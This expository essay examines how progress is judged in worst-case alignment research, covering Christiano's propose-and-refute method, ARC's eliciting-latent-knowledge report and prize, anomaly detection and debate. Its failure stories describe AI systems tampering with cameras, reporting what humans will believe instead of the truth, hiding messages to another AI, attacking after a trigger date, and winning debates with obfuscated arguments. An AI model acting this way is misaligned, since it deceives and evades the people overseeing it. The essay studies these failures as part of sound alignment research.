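# How progress is judged in worst-case alignment research programs

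## Why worst-case alignment research lacks the usual signs of progress

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want of them. A machine learning system can act as if it pursued a goal, yet people have few ways of finding out what the goal is or of changing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, describes its aim as training models to be helpful and honest. It expects current training techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. ARC works mainly on theory, and its approach is worst-case alignment research: the search for alignment methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of failure, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. (ARC's former evaluations group is now a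 separate organisation, METR. "ARC" here means the theory work only.)

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how to search for a training method that prevents egregious misalignment. Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet about what networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out.

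He also requires the method to be competitive, meaning that it must produce a system about as capable as one trained without regard to alignment, at a cost that is not much higher. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, since a developer could just build an AI too weak to be dangerous. He leaves open how much extra cost is tolerable, but says it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much.

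### The propose-and-refute loop

Christiano alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and trying to tell a detailed story in which the algorithm yields a system that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. A plausible story of egregious misalignment is a counterexample, even if it is unlikely. In the comments under the post, Christiano says he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows it is not.

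Christiano's first example is training from human feedback. One model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would score well. In the failure story, the first model comes to represent the world better than the raters understand it. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that the model represents but no human can see. The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras. Faked footage can look better than any future that could really happen, so the search settles on a plan that fakes it. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain. Its plausibility was enough for him to look for another algorithm.

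Before rejecting an algorithm, he tests the story by adding detail. He asks how exactly the model fools people. Perhaps it changes configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He then asks how the attacker reaches the cameras and which planning algorithm found the scheme. Filling in such details tends to expose an incoherent story.

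The next proposal, iterated amplification, gives the human raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would have missed. Christiano's counterexample applies to this method and several related ones. In it, the AI arrives at its picture of the physical world through an enormous search during training, and that picture includes things no camera shows, such as the code running on a particular computer. The search is too large for the assistants to repeat and its intermediate results are too numerous to store, so nobody can divide the work into pieces that an assistant could check. Developers become less competitive if they refuse to rely on the AI's picture, but relying on it brings back the problem of faked footage.

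A third proposal, imitative generalisation, would search only among models of the world that a human can understand with help. Christiano found that his first counterexample to it was inconsistent. He had imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data straight off the simulation. Facts about people and objects would make the human-readable description longer, and so less probable at the outset, without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. But a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. He then tried a weaker version, in which the AI uses concepts that are only somewhat lower-level than human ones, or merely alien, and the same difficulty returned. This version held up as far as he could develop it, so he went back to changing the algorithm.

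When no change to the algorithm helps, the researcher can re-examine the failure stories for contradictions and, if they require a strange sort of world, add an explicit assumption that rules it out. Christiano's example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the claim that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI would use to gain influence. The researcher can also try to merge the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case. Christiano counts such an account as a second kind of "victory condition" because it would show which further assumptions any workable method needs. He put the chance of finding a method that appears to work at 25 to 50 percent, and he thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

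### Parallels in computer science

A commenter on the post recognised the loop as a relative of counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for writing computer programs automatically. The technique solves problems of the form "there is an x such that, for all y, P(x, y) holds". In programming, x is a program, y is an input, and P(x, y) means that the program gives the right output on that input. There may be far too many inputs to try them all, so the method builds up a short list:

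1. Choose any candidate x, and start with an empty list Y.
2. Look for a y that makes P(x, y) false. If there is none, x is a solution.
3. Otherwise add that y to Y, find a new x that satisfies P for every y on the list, and return to step 2.

This helps because no single step has to handle both "there is" and "for all". Step 2 looks for one bad input, and step 3 only has to satisfy a finite list. For alignment, x is a training method, y is a way the world could plausibly be, and P(x, y) means the method is safe in that world.

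The comparison fails at step 2. A program synthesiser can often establish that no failing input exists, and then it stops with a correct program. In alignment research, people search for failures, and finding none does not establish that none exist. Another commenter raised this point with Christiano, distinguishing a method for which nobody can think of a plausible failure from one for which no plausible failure exists. Christiano answered that the difference would not matter until some algorithm survived, which he thought was a long way off. At that stage, researchers would instead look for a reason why no failure story is possible.

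The same commenter cited Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, which studies how separate processes coordinate when each has only part of the information. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) advises anyone working on an impossibility proof to alternate between trying to prove the task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they get stuck. She reports that her intuitions about whether a task was possible had been wrong about half the time.

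One of her cases shows what the alternation can yield. She and her colleagues were studying n processes that take turns using a resource and communicate through a single shared variable. They had proved that, under certain conditions, the variable needs at least n/2 possible values to ensure that no process waits forever. They tried to raise this bound to n, since fewer values could not even record which processes were present, but their attempts at a proof kept failing. They used the reasons for the failures to work out what features a successful algorithm would need, and an algorithm with those features worked with only about n/2 values.

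Christiano's loop also depends on moving back and forth between failed attempts and new proposals. But Lynch's group knew when it had finished, because it had defined the problem exactly. Lynch writes that an impossibility proof "makes no sense at all without rigorous description". Before theorists had a formal model of the turn-taking problem, they solved a slightly different version in each paper, which made the results hard to compare.

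In 2021, worst-case alignment was still at an informal stage. Christiano called its problem statement "incredibly imprecise", and researchers had not settled what makes a story about a method's failure plausible or which assumptions about reality a method may use. He took some comfort from early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret before they arrived at exact definitions of security. He also granted that most of theoretical computer science passes through this stage quickly. Alignment is harder to make precise because nobody can write down every fact in a story about the world, the way a theorist can write down every vertex and edge of a graph on which an algorithm fails.

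### What an empirical program could point to

A team that trains chatbots to refuse dangerous requests can count failures before and after a change in training, and a drop is evidence that the change helped. Worst-case research usually has no system in which to count failures, because it concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can examine, and ARC rejects most algorithms on paper without building them. Even if such systems existed, a count would not be conclusive. The AI in Christiano's first counterexample, for instance, receives excellent ratings because it has taken control of what the raters see.

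Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common score, let outsiders compare methods and track progress from year to year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for most of its history. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC acknowledges that its earlier work on estimating mathematical quantities had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". It has since adopted a numerical standard that measures how well a method estimates a network's average output, but a good score would not by itself produce an aligned AI.

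A third sign of progress is use in products. When a company adopts a safety technique and keeps it, this shows that the technique is at least affordable and compatible with a useful system. In Christiano's scheme, implementation comes near the end, after someone has a precise algorithm with no known failure story. He expected the practical work from then on to outweigh the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. He also saw a role for measurement, such as checking how the overhead of an aligned method grows with scale. But such measurements require a promising proposal, so they are of little use for judging whether theorists are getting closer to one.

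The difficulty extends beyond ARC. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but part of its diagnosis also applies to human theorists. It describes many alignment tasks as "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper observes that in most fields, later experiments or the behaviour of real systems expose hidden mistakes. Alignment lacks a safe version of that process, because a mistaken assurance of safety can lead people to deploy a misaligned system.

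Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through empirical feedback, formal methods or both, and he considers the remaining "conceptual" research harder to evaluate. Failure stories are conceptual research in this sense. ARC's later turn towards theorems and numerical targets can be read as an effort to make some of its research easier to evaluate.

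Without outside measures, researchers have only their own sense of the problem to judge progress by. In 2021, Christiano said the project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he listed the ideas that had changed his mind, including the use of AI assistants in judging outcomes and imitative generalisation. He added that much of this was his own rediscovery of what other people already knew. That may well have been progress, but a reader outside his circle has no good way to tell how much of it was progress for the field.

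### One counterexample against a finite list

A single good counterexample refutes a proposal, but surviving a finite list of counterexamples proves little, because the list depends on the imagination of the people who wrote it. Suppose a method handles twenty known failure stories. Its designers knew those stories when they designed it, and it may still fail on one they hadn't considered.

How much it means that an alignment method has survived depends on who has looked for failures, how hard and for how long. Christiano hopes at best for a set of convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story"; he does not expect a proof of safety. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked why the history of cryptography had not made Christiano more pessimistic, since attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano replied that theorists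 can usually name attacks that a given proof does not cover, and that practical systems fail mostly because few people make security a priority. If he is right, a determined search should find most of the ways an alignment method could fail. If Dai's pessimism is closer to the truth, years without a new counterexample are weaker evidence than they seem. Christiano himself noted that very few people were taking his approach to alignment, which limits how thorough the search can be.

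Refuting a proposal is more clear-cut, but it also takes judgement. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the method but doubted that he could apply it himself. He pointed out that nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a training algorithm will produce, and that he could raise this objection against any proposal. Christiano answered that a failure story has to end in a particular disaster, and that the person telling it should be able to explain how the model thinks and why that leads to the disaster. He accepted that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a proposal has been refuted.

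Even an undisputed counterexample shows only that a method fails in some plausible world, and the method may still work in the actual one. ARC acknowledges that its approach may therefore completely miss strategies that exploit structure found in realistic models. A growing number of refuted proposals also does not show that a solution is near, since refutations would accumulate even if no solution existed. They are more informative when many proposals fail for the same underlying reason, because researchers then know a specific obstacle that a later method must overcome.

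### The evidence offered instead

Researchers in this area have pointed to six kinds of evidence:

- Closed counterexamples are failure stories that a later method avoids, and the main record of them comes from ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its outputs do not show it.
- Theorems can answer a counterexample outright, as has happened in the theory of debate, where AI systems argue against each other before a judge.
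- Formal conjectures turn part of an informal hope into a statement that somebody could prove or refute.
- A numerical standard, ARC's matching sampling principle, asks whether an estimate deduced from a network's structure can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.
- Tests on small networks, including an open contest, show whether methods that look good on paper perform when people run them.
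- Assessments come from people who know the work, among them the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, whose posts on the obstacles facing its research ARC announced on its own site.

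## Closed counterexamples: the record on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a worked record of the propose-and-refute loop. The report goes through nine training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and describes a way each could fail. Several of these strategies address a failure that defeated an earlier one, so the report is useful for examining what a closed counterexample is worth.

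### The diamond and the two reporters

Their example is a diamond in a vault with a camera and more anti-theft devices than people could operate by hand, so an AI operates them. It chooses its actions as in Christiano's first example. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts the camera footage for each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage people would rate as safe. Some highly rated sequences stop the thief, but others leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture.

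If a thief tampers with a camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage. To get at that information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the simplest strategy is to train the reporter on those and hope that it stays honest in the others.

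For their failure story, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that mark which variables depend on which. Given some observations, one can use it to calculate how probable each value of the other variables is. A reporter that does well in training could then work in either of two ways:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, whereas people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching human description.
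- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator both get every training question right, because people judge those situations correctly. If a later plan fools people, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training clearly favours the translator. Any mistakes in the human answers would favour the simulator, since it would make the same ones.

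Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier than this, but they think it would be strange for a method that keeps messy networks honest to fail on a tidy one. They also count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong, for instance because it correctly predicts the consequences of a theft while denying that the theft took place. They have no formal definition of "know" and rely on cases where they think nobody would seriously dispute that the model knows.

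### Changing the training data

The two reporters would give different answers in training if observers got some of the questions wrong and somebody else knew the truth. One strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and afterwards say what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, so training favors the translator.

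A reporter could instead simulate someone who checks all hundred weaknesses. That person would recognise the operator's tricks, since the operator is also human, but would miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to humans. A sufficiently capable AI might find such an attack.

Christiano and colleagues next try using AI assistants to teach people more. The assistants run experiments and explain the results, so that an operator can stage attacks that unaided people would never understand. None of the several proposals for making such assistants honest is complete, but the ELK report assumes for the sake of argument that they work. If they do, this strategy rules out a reporter that simulates unaided people.

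In the new failure story, gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, may learn some things more efficiently than any process that people can follow. For example, a future system that predicts the shapes of proteins might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain them. Because the method has to stay competitive, the assistants get only limited resources, and the predictor may learn things that they never discover. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible with those resources.

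Imitative generalisation, which Christiano had tried in his earlier post, would close this gap by having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But the best model may contain nothing that looks like "diamond" or "robber", and then it is unclear how people could use it to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and the people divide the world up differently. They spend most of the rest of the ELK report on finding how the two ontologies correspond, which they call ontology identification.

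### Penalising the dishonest reporter

Better data had not ruled out the simulator, so Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties on the reporter's structure. They wanted training to produce the translator even where both reporters give the same answers.

A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small, but it favours the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, and its size depends only on that model. The translator needs only something like a dictionary, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a long and intricate translation. A penalty on computing time runs into a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues were less sure of that counterexample, because the translator can reuse work that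 the predictor has already done.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on results the predictor calculates late. The predictor calculates the video last, so the simulator has to wait for it, whereas the translator can answer once the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. Between the tampering and the decision, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. A reporter penalised for relying on late results can stop there and answer "safe".

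Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. The translator depends on the details of one predictor, but the simulator only needs a video, which almost any predictor supplies. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if not. Their last strategy asks the reporter about many related situations and looks for contradictions. They suspected that a reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest, but called their argument "very far from watertight".

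The counterexamples did not discourage the researchers. They had first expected the hard part to be finding any training objective that prefers the translator, but by the end several of their techniques seemed to achieve this in the simplest case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The group was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

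### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the features of the world that had defeated earlier strategies, such as a predictor far larger than the human model and tampering that nobody can ever discover. An entry earned at least $5,000 if it handled all of these features, even if it did not solve ELK. Anyone trying to break such an entry would have to assume something new. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

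The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, so nobody received the $50,000. The prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800 each, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 brought the total to $274,000.

ARC sorted about 90 percent of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each. These were the main ones:

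| Strategy | How it could fail | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with the state of the world | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that would help someone predict human beliefs | The reporter simulates a person in scrambled form, so nobody can reuse its calculations | Honourable mention |
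| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | The reporter hides messages to the other AI in its answers | Prize |
| Require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers | A tiny change in the predictor's state, like adding the word "not", can stand for a large change in the world | Prize |
| Penalise reading too much of the predictor's state | What people will believe can take less information to work out than what is true | Prize |
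| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact summary keeps only what a person would conclude | Prize |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check that the results make sense | The reporter recognises the edit and describes what a person would expect to follow from it | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor adopts a new way of predicting, and adding a simulator for it is simpler than adding a translator | Prize |
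| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor invents situations that make the human model do useful calculations | Prize |

Most of these failures have the same cause. ARC assumes a case in which simulating a person is far simpler and faster than translating honestly. A simulator with a small addition, such as scrambling or a source of random numbers, remains simpler and faster than the translator, so a strategy that rules out one version of the simulator still allows another.

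### What the contest measured

ARC reports that several contest entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. The entries also converged more than it had expected. Its list of credited proposals shows this convergence, with 16 individuals or teams under the idea of making the reporter useful to another AI and 13 under the other five families combined.

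Convergence could mean that there are few plausible approaches and that ARC had already found most of them. But the entrants worked from the same ELK report, with its examples and list of obstacles, and this may well have led them to similar proposals even if better ones exist.

Rediscovery was also part of what ARC wanted. The contest rules said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that prizes were not only for ideas new to ARC. The contest did well on this measure. For the first round alone, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from a field of 30 proposals by 25 people. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 had he not been on ARC's board. These figures show that newcomers could learn within weeks to make proposals ARC respected, but they are little evidence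 of how close anyone was to solving the problem.

The results also depended on ARC's skill as a breaker. A less inventive breaker would have refuted fewer proposals, and the field would have looked closer to a solution.

ARC also had to decide which counterexamples were new. For instance, a reporter can pass messages to another AI through its choice of words. ARC thought this channel was essentially always available, so entries that failed because of it received only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the channel by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. A reporter might still hide messages in claims nobody can check, such as claims about the far side of the moon. ARC regarded that possibility as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to entries it could break only by making it. For entries that penalised reading too much of the predictor's state,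 the counterexample was technically new but had the same structure as one in the ELK report, and ARC found it unclear whether they deserved a prize. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Three fates of a counterexample

A counterexample can drop off the list of open problems in three ways, but only the first fully closes it. A method may answer the counterexample by preventing the failure under the conditions it describes. Researchers may instead add an assumption that rules the counterexample out, or they may reframe the problem and drop the kind of method that the counterexample was about.

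The ELK report contains several answered counterexamples. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer no longer does well in training when the operator labels the data, and one that simulates a thorough but unaided person no longer does well when the operator has AI assistants. In the contest, short answers and consistency checks dealt with the simplest hidden messages. Each fix works against one version of a failure, and a stronger version followed each time. Some fixes also depend on assumptions, such as that somebody can make the AI assistants honest.

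Assumptions narrowed the problem much further. Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside errors in the human labels, which would actively favour the simulator, and left them to an appendix. They also excluded borderline questions, where people might disagree about whether the AI had answered wrongly. The largest omission was learned optimisation, their name for cases in which the predictor does more than draw inferences from a model of the world, such as when it has learned to pursue goals in its own reasoning. They had only a rough hope for dealing with it, and the contest rules advised entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned it before the reporter's training began.

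Christiano's method allows explicit assumptions, and starting with a simple case is reasonable, but a solution would then be proved only for that case. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification was 50 percent or 5 percent of ELK's remaining difficulty, so even a complete answer to every ontology mismatch might have covered only a small part of ELK. They were also fairly sceptical of research that assumes either ontology identification or learned optimisation is solved in order to study the other, because it could miss key difficulties.

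ARC left the counterexamples to the penalties unresolved. Nobody showed that a complexity penalty would work with a very large predictor, or that an honest reporter would always need to read less than a dishonest one. About a year after the ELK report, ARC had moved almost entirely to a different approach.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The new approach is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that a model produces for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the vault. Researchers first collect situations in which the diamond appears safe on camera and is safe. They then look for an explanation, π, of how the predictor's calculations lead it to predict that the diamond stays in place. When the AI considers a new plan whose predicted video shows a safe diamond, they check whether π also explains this prediction.

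Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. If the predictor's forecast includes the swap, its calculations should show this difference, and π should no longer apply.

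An explanation may combine many separate reasons, and nobody knows in advance which of them are bad. ARC proposes to deal with this by choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons in the training data. If the reasons are separate and reason k accounts for a share p_k of the cases, a set of reasons S is "plausibly good" when

Σ_{k in S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε) Σ_k p_k.

The method flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to account for it. Suppose that in 70 percent of training cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.99 percent because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.01 percent because of tampering. With ε at 0.1 percent, a set that leaves out tampering still covers 99.99 percent of cases and is plausibly good, so the method flags a new case of tampering. A set that leaves out the lock covers only 70.01 percent, too little to be plausibly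 good, so the method doesn't flag new cases in which the lock stops the thief.

The same rule can raise false alarms. If a billion equally common reasons make the diamond appear safe and ε is one in a billion, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, making a harmless case look suspicious. ARC thought such errors would be manageable but was more concerned about useful plans that are new. If nobody tries to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a thief is as unusual as tampering with the camera.

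One possible remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, its presence explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. A thief has to fake each separately. The method would therefore look for the common cause of the two readings and allow any new plan whose readings also come from that cause. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it understood explanations better.

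Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, pressed Mark Xu on the same difficulty in 2023. Xu, a co-author of the ELK report, discussed an AI that behaves well until day 50 and then attacks. If training stops at day 40, the AI's check for whether it is still before day 50 gives the same result throughout training, so a different result after deployment is an anomaly. But a harmless AI that has never seen a date in 2024 will also encounter something new on 1 January of that year. Xu hoped that a good account of "mechanism" would separate the two cases, but conceded that he did not really know what he meant by the word.

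### What the reframing left unresolved

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not need a reporter, so there is no simulator for training to choose by mistake. The old counterexamples to penalties no longer apply, but only because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer proposes penalties. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names three of the new problems: defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It considered finding explanations the main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to think this was feasible.

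The checking may also be difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this question, which an example from number theory can illustrate. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. The same is true of some numbers that are not prime, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Both kinds of number pass the test, but for different reasons, and a slightly stronger test tells them apart quickly. For anomaly detection to work in the worst case, researchers would need a similar way to separate honest predictions from tampering in any network, and no theorem guarantees that one exists.

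ARC argued that these problems were worth accepting in exchange for the old ones. It thought that where its methods for finding explanations failed, gradient descent might be unable to learn an honest reporter even from perfect labels. Every approach to ELK would fail in such cases, so the difficulty would not be specific to anomaly detection. And if ARC could solve the other parts, leaving only the problem of finding explanations, it would have made real progress by reducing ELK to a purely algorithmic problem.

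This outcome is hard to score against the hopes of 2021. After a year, ARC had a formulation it preferred, but neither a solution nor a clear account of why ELK is hard. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely result was that "we just get nothing". He added that experiments could not easily measure progress, because simple methods already did well on existing anomaly detection tests, though he did not expect those methods to work in more complicated settings.

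By 2026, the approach had become a minor part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that the hope sounds sensible in English but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone offered serious evidence for it. He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, mostly on the back burner.

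Winer's statement affects how to read the lack of a decisive counterexample to anomaly detection. Christiano and colleagues relied on being able to make a strategy more precise whenever somebody asked, and when they couldn't, they treated that as a failure to learn from. Without a definition of "explanation", a critic cannot describe a case in which the method definitely gives the wrong answer, because a defender can always reply that the right definition would handle it. The complexity penalty was a better proposal in that it was clear enough for ARC to refute in a few paragraphs.

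### Why a count misleads

After the three steps in the early part of the ELK report, the AI could still learn to say what people would believe, even though each step could be counted as closing a counterexample. Operator labels deal with the ordinary observer, AI assistants deal with the thorough one, and imitative generalisation, if it works, deals with the person whose knowledge is limited by the resources science requires. Describing the observers in finer detail would add to the count without making the vault any safer.

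A better test is whether a method handles a whole counterexample family, meaning every version that fails for the same reason. The ELK report and the contest did not close the main family, the human simulator, by that test. Some version of it remained a plausible outcome for all nine strategies and for nearly every main category of contest entry, although ARC was unsure of a few of those counterexamples. The exception was the proposal to hand work to a model of human reasoning, where a simulator would gain nothing. ARC's counterexample there was a reporter that describes an invented situation to get useful calculations done. The work did show how many different-looking strategies fail for the same reason, which a count of closed cases would not show.

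A counterexample that researchers leave behind can also return. Some contest entrants hoped to recognise a simulator by the human-like reasoning inside it. ARC objected that the reporter might be a scrambled program, and pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. Four years later, Winer raises the same obstacle for ARC's current plan to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. If the weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC now plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. This may overcome the obstacle, but Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the problem.

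The problem illustrated by the diamond example also remains. Winer writes that an aligned AI must make the world good rather than make its user think the world is good, and calls telling the two apart a real technical problem. ARC has spent very little time on that part of the plan recently.

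## A counterexample answered by a theorem: obfuscated arguments in debate

ARC moved on from most of its counterexamples to ELK strategies without answering them, but theorists of AI debate, a related approach, have tried to answer their main counterexample with a proof. The counterexample emerged from experiments with people in 2020, and the first version of the proof appeared in 2025.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

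*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue. Given a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

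A debate can also spare the judge most of the work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single step that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is running, which the judge can check without understanding the whole program.

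The central theorem of *AI safety via debate* is about an idealised debate judged by a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human. Such an algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only questions in the class P. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can answer questions in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. With many rounds of debate and optimal play on both sides, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

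Suppose a debater defends a conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. An opponent who knows where the error is can say which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks only that one. The theorem assumes optimal play, which means the opponent can find the error even if finding it would take an astronomical amount of computation.

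### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the debate game, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued.

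The researchers had no fix for one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which both sides know there is an error but neither knows where. The recipe is simple:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer.
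3. Argue that the subclaim is true, using another subclaim chosen in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. The debater does not need to know which assumptions are false.

In the 1,000-step example, an honest opponent who cannot locate the error has to guess which half contains it at every halving, and reaches the false step in about one of every 1,000 debates. The judge could check steps at random instead, but would need 500 checks for an even chance of finding the error. A judge able to make that many checks would hardly need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full for somebody to check.

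A judge who distrusted all such arguments would also reject some honest ones. An honest argument can have 1,000 steps that must all hold, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them is false without saying which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, two estimates of the chance of an error, and a few checked steps that were correct. In the experiments, two honest physics arguments reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 claims, and the errors are independent, the judge should be only about 74 percent sure that all 30 are true.

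Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number known to have smaller factors that nobody has found. The honest debater shows that a fast test classifies the number as composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano did not think this pair of arguments would fool a judge, since the two look so different, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

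The researchers had hoped that debate could verify anything for which a human-understandable argument exists, even one of exponential length. They came to think that a judge could trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it contains many errors. For example, if a 1,000-step argument remains valid with any 100 steps wrong, a failed version must have more than 100 errors, and 22 random checks will find at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either sort, and that the problem affects iterated amplification as well as debate. The problem is a family of counterexamples because it threatens methods that check a long argument by breaking it into pieces.

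### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent checks the steps and stops the debate at a false one, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step example, the opponent does up to 1,000 checks and the judge does one.

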